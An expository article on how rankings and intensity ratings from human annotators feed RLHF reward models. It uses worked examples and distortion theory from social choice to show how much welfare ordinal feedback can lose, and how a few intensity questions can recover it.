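# Rankings and intensity ratings as human feedback for reward models, and what distortion theory predicts about them

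## How people's judgements become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can specify in advance what a good output is. It began with simulated robots and Atari games, moved to language models, and became famous with the release of ChatGPT. In the first of its two main stages, developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any answer a numerical score, to judgements from human annotators. In the second, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

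In most of these judgements, an annotator marks the better of two answers, usually without indicating whether the difference is trivial or enormous. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, uses a measure called distortion to describe how much worse a decision can be when this information is missing. It also has theorems on how much of that loss a few questions about intensity can recover.

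RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. Human preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. For these qualities, there is no obvious unit for measuring how much better one response is than another.

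### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The language model, which already follows instructions, generates two answers. Answer A is a short, friendly reassurance that an occasional dose is usually fine. Answer B is a longer warning that some combinations can harm the kidneys, with advice to check with a pharmacist. An annotator picks A. The data point consists of the prompt, the winner (A) and the loser (B).

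To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking was an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six of them and a ranking of nine contains 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

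The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect those numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Put another way, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks A. Fitting the model means adjusting the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

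loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand. The loss on a single comparison keeps shrinking as the winner's lead grows, so only disagreement elsewhere in the data limits that lead. If a share p of annotators choose A over B, the loss is smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p. The reward model therefore learns how far apart to score two answers only from how often people choose one over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets typically contain just one comparison per pair. The network has to infer these frequencies by pooling similar prompts and answers.

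In the final stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers hold the model close to a reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before preference training. The training objective is

maximise: average r − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. (Many papers write this weight as β, which the distortion literature uses for something else.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their method, direct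 preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It fits the language model directly to the comparisons, with a loss that has the same optimum.

The objective has an exact solution, and for two answers it reads

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

The size of the score gap therefore matters as well as its sign. When λ is small, even a modest gap makes the trained model overwhelmingly favor the higher-scoring response.

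### What a choice leaves out

Feedback that gives only an order, such as "A is better than B" or a full ranking, is ordinal. Feedback that also gives how good an option is, or how much better, on a scale whose differences have meaning, is cardinal. Both kinds give information about utilities, where a utility is a number for how much an option is worth to a particular person. When an annotator chooses between two options, the choice shows which one has the higher utility for them. An intensity query, which the theory papers call a value query, asks one person for the numerical value of one option.

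The usual argument for sticking to ordinal feedback is that people find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on a preference. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the main reason economists have traditionally worked with rankings. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) adds that rankings protect the privacy of people who would rather not reveal their exact utilities.

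Suppose three people judge the two ibuprofen answers. Ana and Ben are healthy and slightly prefer the short one, answer A. Carla has weak kidneys, so answer A is worthless to her and answer B is exactly what she needs.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Answer A wins the vote two to one, although B does more good in total. The reward model fitted to these three choices scores A above B by log 2, or about 0.69, because σ(log 2) is two thirds. Training against that score with λ = 0.1, from a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, raises the odds of A over B to exp(log 2 / 0.1) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The trained policy almost always gives A, even though two of the three people hardly cared, so Carla will almost never see the warning.

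This can happen even when no annotator makes a mistake, because a single score has to represent people who want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's combined choices. When there are more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them much as the Borda rule, a voting method, would.

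The example assumes that each person always picks the answer they prefer. Gölz and colleagues instead treat choices as noisy, with person i picking A over B with probability σ(β × (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))), where uᵢ is that person's utility and β is the inverse temperature. When β is high, people almost always pick the answer they prefer, as in the table. When β is low, people with mild preferences often pick the answer they like less, so how often they pick each answer gives some information about the intensity of their preferences.

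### Measuring the loss

The totals in the table are utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities for an option. Some papers use the average instead, which leaves every comparison between options unchanged. Writing W(y) for the welfare of answer y, the distortion of a selection method f is

distortion(f) = worst case of ( highest achievable W / W of what f selects )

The worst case runs over every pattern of feedback the method might receive and over every set of utilities that could have produced it. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that the method can end up with a third of the welfare that was available. The method may also select a lottery over answers, in which case W is the expected welfare. (Average distortion, a gentler relative, draws the utilities at random instead of taking the worst.)

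In the table, picking A yields a total utility of 1.2 when 1.8 was possible, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who sees only the votes has to consider every set of utilities that fits them. Suppose each person's two utilities add up to 1. The worst case for picking A is that Ana and Ben are indifferent, at 0.5 for each option, while Carla gives B her full 1. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, a ratio of 2. The worst case for picking B is that Ana and Ben give A their full 1 while Carla is indifferent. Then A is worth 2.5 and B only 0.5, a ratio of 5. So the majority's choice, A, is the safer pick on this evidence, even though B is better in the table. Choosing at random, with probability 8/13 for A, lowers the worst ratio further, to 1.44. No method that uses only these three votes can guarantee a lower ratio, because the votes don't show how strongly anyone feels.

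An even split is worse. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, describes a population in which half prefer each of two options. One half is nearly indifferent, and the other half values only its own favourite. A rule that picks the nearly indifferent half's favourite achieves a third of the welfare that the other option would have produced, and nobody could tell from the votes that the other option was better.

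The benchmark is slightly different for language model training. A KL limit restricts how far the model may move from its reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues compare it with the best policy within the same limit. This avoids penalizing a method for welfare that no policy within the limit could achieve.

### Putting people on a common scale

All of this adds Ana's utilities to Carla's, which makes sense only if they share a scale. Multiplying Carla's utilities by 100 would change none of her choices, but her preferences alone would then decide which option has the highest total. Aziz (2019) observes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that without a common scale, a utilitarian sum favours whoever has the most magnified utilities and encourages people to exaggerate.

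The standard remedy is to normalise each person's utilities. Unit-sum normalisation makes them non-negative and has them add to 1 across the options, as in the table. Unit-range normalisation sets the person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Ebadian and colleagues require only that the best option be worth 1 and do not fix the value of the worst. Aziz compares unit-sum normalisation to giving each voter one vote to spread over the options, so that everyone has an equal say.

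This choice can decide which answer wins. Under the strict definition, the table is rescaled so that each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. With only two answers, everyone's favourite is worth 1 and the other answer 0, so Ana's mild preference counts as much as Carla's very strong one. The majority's choice, A, then wins by 2 to 1. Under the looser definition, dividing each person's numbers by their largest gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 2.33, so the minority's choice wins. Adding a third, dangerous answer that everyone rates at 0 would make the strict definition give the same totals for A and B as the looser one. Whether a preference counts as mild can therefore depend on which other answers are on the list, which is awkward when a language model can generate endlessly many.

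Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on the scale's zero point, and a distortion figure is meaningful only when the scale is given. Adding 1 to every number in the table changes the totals to 4.2 and 4.8, which lowers the distortion from picking A from 1.5 to 1.14 without changing anyone's preferences.

An older objection, which Aziz traces to the economist Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, is that comparing one person's utility with another's is illegitimate. Normalising does not answer this objection, because it replaces an unknown exchange rate between people with a stipulated one. Aziz concedes that part of the motive for normalising is technical, since without some bound on utilities there is little hope of proving a useful guarantee. According to Ebadian and colleagues, if utilities can be any non-negative numbers, no method that uses only rankings can beat picking an option at random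 by more than a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues make the weaker assumption that every utility lies between 0 and 1, which lets one person care less than another about everything.

### The question

A developer with a fixed number of annotator hours can use all of them to ask "which is better?", or use part of them to ask some of the annotators "how much?" and the rest to ask "which is better?". The developer then trains a model on the dataset from each plan. When does the second model give its users higher utilitarian welfare than the first?

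The three-person example shows why the answer is not obvious. If the method must pick one answer outright, still on the unit-sum scale, and only Carla is asked for her utilities, her report of 0 and 1 does not improve the best available guarantee. Whichever answer the method picks, the worst-case ratio is 2, because Ana and Ben might feel strongly or not at all. If Ana is also asked and reports 0.6 and 0.4, picking B guarantees a ratio no worse than 1.14, whatever Ben feels, provided that Ana and Carla mean the same thing by their numbers. The same time could have been spent collecting plain choices from more people, which would show more exactly how the wider population splits but leave everyone's intensity unknown.

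Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice, so they could price about 910 to 940 comparisons in the time it takes to make 1,000 plain choices. The figure is anecdotal, and it covers the price of an improvement, which may be easier to judge than the value of a single answer. Their problem also differs from Carla's. They study one developer's preferences across many prompts, where a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt can win fewer comparisons than a model with slightly better style on two others. In both settings, a large gain and a small one each count as one win in the data.

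In distortion theory, Amanatidis and colleagues assume that everyone's complete ranking is already known and count only the additional intensity queries. They also assume that the answers are exact or off by at most a constant factor. An annotation project has to pay for the rankings too, and it has no guarantee that people's intensity ratings are that accurate.

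## The case against rankings alone

Complete rankings are the most information that ordinal feedback can provide. If a method can choose badly even when everyone ranks every option honestly and without error, collecting more comparisons will not fix the problem. Most of distortion theory studies this best case.

In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion with software agents in mind. A program usually has an exact utility for every candidate, so an election that uses only orderings discards information the program already has. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues applied the same mathematics to people, who may have utilities but would struggle to report them.

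### Without a common scale

Suppose first that utilities can be any non-negative numbers, and that two people rank two options in opposite orders. Whichever option the rule picks, the person who prefers the other one may value it at a million, or any larger number, while every other utility is 1. Ebadian and Shah's *Every Bit Helps* therefore lists the distortion of rankings alone as unbounded when the rule must pick a single winner.

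Choosing the winner by lottery limits the loss, but the limit is high. If each of m options is somebody's favourite, any lottery gives at least one of them a chance of 1/m or less. Boutilier and colleagues point out that one person may care enormously about that option while all other utilities are close to zero. The lottery then achieves at most about 1/m of the available welfare.

This is a weak argument against rankings, because it gives one person unlimited weight. The stronger results use unit-sum utilities.

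### Ten options and 90 voters

Suppose 90 voters, in nine groups of ten, rank ten options. Each group has a different favourite, and every voter ranks the tenth option, b, second.

Suppose the rule picks b. The voters may value only their favourites, at 1 each. Then b has a total value of 0, every favourite has a total value of 10, and the ratio between them is infinite.

Suppose instead that the rule picks one group's favourite, called a. The ten voters in that group may value all ten options equally, at 0.1, while the other 80 split their utility equally between their own favourite and b:

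| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Each of a's 10 supporters | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other 80 voters | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 41 |

The ratio is 41, and it would be the same for any of the nine favourites. So no deterministic rule, meaning one that always names a single winner, can guarantee better than 41 on these rankings. In one scenario b is worthless and in the other it is by far the best option, yet the ballots are identical. (Asking each voter what their favourite is worth would tell the scenarios apart.)

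With m options arranged in the same way, the ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 181 for 20 options and 4,901 for 100. The loss grows on the order of m² because two weaknesses multiply. The winner has few first places, since voters spread them over m − 1 options, and each first place may be worth only 1/m.

Amanatidis and colleagues recount that Procaccia and Rosenschein had proved only a lower bound of order m on the loss. An evenly split population is enough to produce a loss that large. In that example, going from two options to ten raises the ratio from 3 to 11, because an indifferent supporter may then value a favourite at only 0.1. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, by Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), raised the lower bound to order m².

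It goes no higher, because plurality, which picks the option with the most first-place votes, never loses more than a factor of m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the proof. With ten options and 90 voters, the plurality winner has at least nine first-place votes. Each adds at least 0.1 to its welfare, since a voter's favourite is worth at least as much to them as their average option, which is worth 0.1. The winner's welfare is therefore at least 0.9. No option's welfare can exceed 90, so the ratio is at most 100.

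Plurality does surprisingly well for a rule that ignores everything below the top of each ballot. Rules that use all the pairwise comparisons can do much worse. In the example, b beats every other option by 80 votes to 10, so the Borda rule picks it, even though the ratio can then be infinite. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would also score b highest. If the voters' lower rankings are balanced, so that the nine favourites do equally well against each other, b's score is log 8 higher than each of theirs, because b wins eight comparisons out of nine. Training with λ = 0.1, from a reference policy that gives all ten answers equally often, then makes b 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as any other answer.

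The bound applies to choices without noise. Option b can be worthless, or nearly so, only if voters see almost no difference between b and the eight options below it, yet still put b ahead every time. Real annotators with such faint preferences would often choose the other way, which would shrink b's lead in the data.

### Why a lottery does better

Drawing one of the ten options at random, without using the ballots, always gives an expected welfare of 9, because the 90 voters' utilities add up to 90 and each option has a one in ten chance. No option can be worth more than 45, which b reaches if every voter splits their utility evenly between b and their favourite. The worst ratio therefore falls from 41 to 5.

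Using the ballots to set the probabilities helps further. One such lottery gives b half of the probability and splits the other half equally among the nine favourites. If b is worthless, each favourite is worth 10 and the lottery achieves 5. If b is worth 45, the lottery achieves 25. In the worst case, the best option is worth about 2.2 times what the lottery achieves. This happens when one favourite is third on everyone else's list and those voters divide their utility equally among their top three. A fixed choice fails because some set of utilities makes it terrible. But the utilities that make b worthless make the favourites valuable, so a lottery that includes both always gets a share of the welfare.

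Boutilier and colleagues proved that this hedging has a limit. In an example with 100 options, 1,000 voters split into ten groups of 100, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. If that option's supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 900 voters value every option at 0.01, it is worth 109 in total and every other option is worth 9. The lottery's expected welfare is then at most 19, so the best option's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high. With m options and √m groups, this ratio grows in proportion to √m.

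They also found a simple lottery that comes close to this limit. Half of the time, it draws an option uniformly at random. The other half, it draws an option with probability proportional to its score. An option scores 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. An option in kth place can be worth at most 1/k to that voter, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. An option's welfare is therefore at most its score. If the best option has a high score, the weighted draw selects it often enough. If it has a low score, it cannot be much better than the average option, so the uniform draw is good enough. The lottery's distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). More complicated rules narrowed the remaining gap, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues closed it in 2022 with a rule whose distortion is of order √m.

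Bounds of this kind omit constants, which matter when annotators compare only a few answers at a time. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) calculates the distortion of scoring rules for short lists. These rules award points for each position in a ranking, then either choose the top scorer or pick an option at random with probability proportional to its points.

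| Number of options | Best scoring rule found, single winner | Best scoring rule, lottery | No lottery of any kind can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

So the loss can be serious with far fewer than ten options, at least for rules that name one winner. The same paper proves that, in the worst case, each person divides their utility equally among some number of top options and gives the rest nothing. The 90-voter example has this form, with shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/10. The result holds because any utilities that fit a ranking are a mixture of such patterns, and for a given lottery a mixture cannot be worse than its worst pattern.

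A language model samples its answers, so in principle it could spread probability across several of them, as a randomized voting rule does. Standard RLHF does little to encourage this, and a policy that gives one answer a billion times as often as any other is effectively deterministic. The distortion figures for rules that pick a single winner therefore seem more relevant to ordinary reward-model training.

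It is harder to choose m, the number of options, because a chatbot could give an enormous number of answers to any prompt. A bound that grows with m is uninformative when m is that large. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) replaces the number of options with the number of features that people care about. If each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of d features, deterministic rules still have a distortion of at least order d². This bound is more useful for chatbots if people judge answers on a few qualities, such as accuracy and tone, but nobody can determine d just by looking at a preference dataset.

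### When preferences reflect distances

All these bounds allow any utilities that fit a person's ranking and add up to 1. Metric distortion gives much smaller bounds by assuming instead that every person and every option is a point in some unknown space, where the distance between them measures how badly the option suits the person. The aim is to pick the option with the smallest average distance to everyone. The idea comes from politics, where voters tend to prefer candidates whose views are close to their own.

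Suppose options a and b are two units apart, and the best option is the one with the smallest total distance from the voters. One voter stands halfway between the options and happens to rank a first. Another stands at b. The voters' distances from a are 1 and 2, for a total of 3, while their distances from b are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. A rule that uses only the rankings has one vote for each option, so it might pick a, whose total is three times the smallest possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 2, twice the smallest.

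More options do not make this much worse because of the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Someone who ranks a first is at least as far from b as from a, so their distance from b is at least half the distance between a and b. Each vote for a therefore adds at least that much to b's total distance from the voters. Under unit-sum utilities, someone who votes for a may be completely indifferent between the options, and the vote puts no comparable limit on how good b might be.

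Deterministic rules can guarantee a metric distortion of 3 for any number of options, but no lower. Lotteries can guarantee less, and researchers have nearly determined how much less. The best guarantee was 2.753 in 2024 and then fell to 2.5. In August 2026, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) lowered it to 2.1441. In September, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. No lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2.11264.

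These guarantees require everyone's full ranking, which an RLHF dataset rarely contains. Developers can more realistically estimate the share of people who prefer one option to another, for each pair of options. Those shares alone are enough to keep the distortion below a constant. The best possible distortion is 3 for a lottery, and Lin and Wang (2026) showed in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* that it is between 3.1828 and 3.8284 for a deterministic rule.

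If people's judgements of chatbot answers behaved like distances, the case against rankings would lose much of its force. There is a reason to doubt that they do. Suppose Ana, who is healthy, would be almost perfectly served by either of the two ibuprofen answers. She is then close to both, which puts the answers close to each other. It follows that Carla, with her weak kidneys, cannot have much at stake between them. But an answer can be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few, and that is the kind of case in which intensity matters most. (The figures also measure different things. A metric distortion of 3 means three times the lowest cost, which is not the same as a third of the highest welfare.)

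### One developer, many prompts

The voting results all turn on disagreement between people. Whitfill and Slocum argue that orderings lose too much even when there is only the developer to satisfy, who has preferences over whole models. A model π gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). If the developer's preferences satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), some function r represents them, and the developer prefers whichever model has the higher value of

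U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) × r(x, y)

Adding a constant to r on any one prompt doesn't change the preference, and neither does multiplying r by the same positive number on every prompt. Scaling up r on only one prompt does change the preference, because it makes that prompt matter more. But the answers to that prompt stay in the same order, so comparing them can't reveal the change.

Their theorem concerns algorithms that receive only such comparisons, each between two answers to the same prompt. No such algorithm, however many comparisons it receives, can output the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

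The proof uses two models and two prompts. One prompt is the ibuprofen question and the other asks for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better poem. They are identical on every other prompt, and no other model is feasible. One developer runs a health service and values the better medical answer at 10 and the better poem at 1. A second developer sells greeting cards and reverses those values. Both rank model 1 higher on the ibuprofen prompt and model 2 higher on the poem, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm must therefore return the same model, or the same lottery over models, for both developers, and at least one of them does not get the model they prefer.

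This argument depends on the restriction to feasible models. If a third model combined the good medical answer with the good poem, both developers would choose it, and the comparisons would be enough to identify it. Trade-offs arise because a network has limited capacity and must stay near its reference policy. They seem to occur in practice. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum found that loss rose from start to finish on 27% of the validation prompts they tracked, although the overall loss fell.

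A reward model trained on rankings estimates intensity from how often annotators choose one answer over the other, but that frequency depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

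The theorem shows that no algorithm can meet the demanding standard of always being optimal, but it does not measure the loss when one falls short. If the health service valued the medical improvement at 1.01 and the poem at 1, it would lose almost nothing from the choice of the wrong model, yet that choice would still count as a failure under the theorem. The theorem also does not indicate how often developers would face a choice in which the weights matter.

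Distortion theory could be used to measure the loss, since U(π) is utilitarian welfare if each prompt is treated as a voter and each model as an option. But its finite bounds for deterministic rules require a normalisation such as unit-sum, which would give every prompt the same total utility to divide among the models. A developer who cares more about medical questions than about poems rejects that assumption, and without a normalisation the loss is again unbounded.

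The proof also depends on annotators comparing only responses to the same prompt. Asking "would you rather have the better medical answer or the better poem?" would distinguish the two developers, and the answer would still be only a ranking. The theorem therefore shows a limit of comparisons within single prompts, but not that the remedy has to be a number. Comparing whole models would work in principle, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. They instead ask annotators to price improvements, because money puts every prompt on one scale. They prove that training on those prices would find the developer's preferred model if annotators accurately priced every possible improvement.

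## The case for a few intensity questions

The 90 voters in the example ranked every option honestly, but their rankings left open whether option b was worthless or by far the best. Asking every voter to value all ten options would settle this, but would take 900 answers. Since 2019, when Amanatidis and colleagues posed the problem, researchers have worked out how much a few answers per person can help.

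In their setting, a rule takes as input everyone's full ranking and each person's answers to λ intensity queries, where λ is a whole number such as 1 or 2 and is unrelated to the KL weight in reward-model training. Most of the resulting guarantees hold for any non-negative utilities, without unit-sum or any other normalisation, because the answers are assumed to share a common scale, so that Ana's 0.6 and Carla's 0.6 stand for equal amounts of good.

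### The top of each list

The simplest plan is to ask each person to value their top λ options. The rule adds up the answers for each option, counts every unknown value as zero and picks the option with the highest total. With m options, its distortion is at most

1 + (m − 1) / λ

To prove this, call the rule's choice y and the best option x. The answers about x add up to at most y's total, or the rule would have picked x. People who gave no answer about x rank λ other options above it, so they value x at no more than the average of their λ answers. Summed over all these people, the averages come to at most 1/λ of all the answers about the other m − 1 options. None of those options has a higher total than y, so the part of x's welfare that comes from people who gave no answer about it is at most (m − 1)/λ times y's total.

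For ten options, this guarantees a distortion of at most 10 with one question per person, 5.5 with two and 4 with three.

Consider again the scenario in which b is worth 41. The ten supporters of option a value everything at 0.1, and the other 80 voters split their utility evenly between their own favourite and b. If the rule asks each voter only about their favourite, it gets these totals:

| | Total of the answers | True total |
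|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other eight favourites | 5 | 6 |
| b | 0 | 41 |

The rule picks one of the eight favourites with a total of 5. Its true worth is 6, because a's supporters also value it at 0.1 each, so the best option is worth 6.8 times as much. This is much better than the ratio of 41 from picking a, but the rule still does not pick b.

The simple rule would not have to overlook b if it assumed unit-sum utilities. A voter who values their favourite at 0.5 has 0.5 left for the other nine options, and b is the best of those nine, so it must be worth at least 0.5/9, or about 0.056, to that voter. Given these answers, picking b guarantees a ratio of at most about 1.8. The simple rule does not use this inference, which allows its guarantee to cover utilities of any size.

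Because b happens to be second on everyone's list, a second question to each voter, about their second-place option, reveals b's full value of 41, and the rule picks it. Suppose instead that b were third, that the nine favourites shared the second places equally, and that every voter valued their top three options at 1 each. Then b would be worth 90 and each favourite 20, but the answers would reveal only the favourites' values, so the rule would pick an option worth 4.5 times less than b. With 1,000 options in the same arrangement, the factor would be about 500. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that if every voter is asked about the same λ positions in their ranking, any rule's distortion without normalisation is at least of order m/λ, whichever positions are chosen. Doing better requires asking different voters about different positions.

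### Searching further down

In their better method, each person first says how much their favourite option is worth, v. The method then searches that person's ranking for the last option worth at least v/√m, where m is the number of options. Values can only fall further down a ranking, so asking about the middle option rules out half of the remaining list each time. With 1,000 options, this takes about ten questions.

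The rule then counts the favourite at v, every other option above the cut-off at v/√m and everything below it at zero. This understates the options above the cut-off by a factor of at most √m, and each value it ignores is smaller than v/√m. Together, these errors give a distortion of at most 2√m, which is 63 for 1,000 options. Using the 11 questions on the top of the list instead would guarantee only a distortion of at most 92.

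Extra cut-offs reduce the distortion further. With k of them, spaced at equal ratios, the bound is 2m^(1/(k+1)), at a cost of about k log m questions per person. Ten cut-offs on a list of 1,000 options bring the distortion below 4, but each person may have to answer about 100 questions. If the number of cut-offs grows in proportion to log m, the distortion stays below a constant however long the list is, and the number of questions grows in proportion to log² m. (Nearly all of these questions can take the form "is this option at least d times as good as that one?")

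For short lists, searching for a cut-off is wasted effort. With ten options, finding one cut-off takes about five questions and guarantees a distortion of at most 6.3, while asking about the top five options guarantees at most 2.8.

### Stable committees

Even 11 questions per person is a lot to ask. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, looks for the best use of just two. The first has to be about each person's favourite option, because without normalisation its value could be arbitrarily large if nobody asked about it. In their method, the second is about each person's favourite on a shortlist of about √m options. If no more than √m people prefer any one outside option to everything on the shortlist, the distortion is of order √m.

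Such a shortlist does not always exist. If every possible ranking of the options is equally common, any shortlist leaves some fixed share of people who would prefer the same outside option, and in a large enough population that share is more than √m people. The guarantee therefore covered only cases with about as many options as people, or more. Most elections have many more people than options. The group suspected that a solution would have to choose later questions based on earlier answers.

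Ebadian and Shah found a solution of that kind. They limit the objectors to a share of the population instead of a fixed number, and they give more weight to people who have more at stake. Their main tool, the stable committee, comes from research on fair representation. A committee of k options is stable if there is no outside option that a group with 1/k of the total weight all prefer to everything on the committee. The idea is that a group with that much weight has a fair claim to one of the k seats.

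Exactly stable committees may not exist. Suppose three people rank A, B and C in a cycle (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) and put D, E and F below them. Three others rank D, E and F in a similar cycle and put A, B and C below. Any committee of three has at most one option from one of the cycles. If it has only A from the first cycle, two people prefer C to everything on the committee. They hold a third of the weight, which is enough to claim a seat. The same objection applies to every other committee of three.

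Ebadian and Shah therefore use approximately stable committees, where the objectors may have up to α/k of the weight. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, proved that a committee with α = 32 always exists, whatever the weights, and that no α below 2 can always be achieved. They also proved that α = 16 is enough for ranked options. Later work reduced this to 9.82 and then to 5.03, and the current figure is 4.91, from Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*.

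Writing M for the number of people or the number of options, whichever is smaller, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Ask everyone what their favourite option is worth. The answer becomes that person's weight.
2. Using these weights, choose an approximately stable committee of M^(1−1/λ) options.
3. Ask everyone what their favourite committee member is worth. This answer replaces the old weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with committees of M^(1−2/λ) options, then M^(1−3/λ) and so on, until each person has answered λ questions.
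5. For each person and option, record the highest value that the answers guarantee. (If Ana values B at 0.4 and ranks A above B, then A is worth at least 0.4 to her.) Pick the option with the highest recorded total.

Suppose there are 1,000 options and at least 1,000 people, each of whom answers three questions. They first choose from all 1,000 options, then from a committee of 100, and finally from a committee of ten.

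### The second question in the 90-voter example

With ten options and two questions, the committee should have about three members (√10). The first answers give each of a's supporters a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 80 voters a weight of 0.5, for a total of 41.

A committee without b would consist of three of the nine favourites. Because b is second on every list, every voter whose favourite was missing would prefer b to the whole committee. Even if the committee included three of the heavier groups' favourites, with a combined weight of 15, the objectors would have the remaining 26, or 63% of the total.

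A good committee of three never provokes an objection that large. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short proof of the bound that Song and his co-authors had found. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery over the options with the following property. Take any option, and count the voters who would prefer it to a random draw from the lottery with probability above t. They are at most a share 1 − t of the electorate. Now draw a committee of k options from that lottery. The chance that none of them is high enough on a given voter's list to rule out such an objection is at most t^k, so at least one possible committee fails no more than a share t^k of the voters. Anyone who objects belongs to one of these two groups, and the objectors' share is at most

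1 − t + t^k

For a committee of three, the best choice of t is 0.58, which gives a bound of 61.5%. (For five, the lowest bound is 46.5%, so every election has five options such that no majority prefers an outside option to all five.) The proof also works for weighted voters. Voters with at least 63% of the weight would object to a committee without b, so a committee that meets the 61.5% bound must include b.

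Suppose the committee consists of b and two of the heavier groups' favourites. The 20 supporters of those favourites repeat their first answer, which adds no information. Of the other 70 voters, 60 report a value of 0.5 for b and a's ten supporters report 0.1. That gives b a recorded total of 31, while no other option has more than 5, so the rule picks b, the best option.

If b is worthless instead, everyone's first answer is 1. Voters with 67% of the weight would then object to leaving out b, so it again has to be on the committee. The voters who rate it answer 0, and the rule picks one of the favourites, which are all worth 10. Two questions per voter, or 180 answers instead of 900, are enough to make the best choice in both scenarios.

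### Why the algorithm works

Suppose we ask each person two questions, and the committee has k members and is stable up to the constant α. Let x be the best option and W the total of the first answers.

Some people may prefer x to every member of the committee. By stability, their combined weight is at most αW/k. Each of them values x no more than their favourite, so together they get at most αW/k from x. At most M options are somebody's favourite, so at least one option has a recorded total of at least W/M, and the winner's total is no lower. These people therefore contribute at most αM/k times the winner's welfare to x's welfare.

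Everyone else likes some committee member at least as much as x. What they get from x is then no more than the total of the second answers. Those answers concern only k options, so the winner must have a recorded total of at least 1/k of their sum. Adding the two parts gives

distortion ≤ αM/k + k
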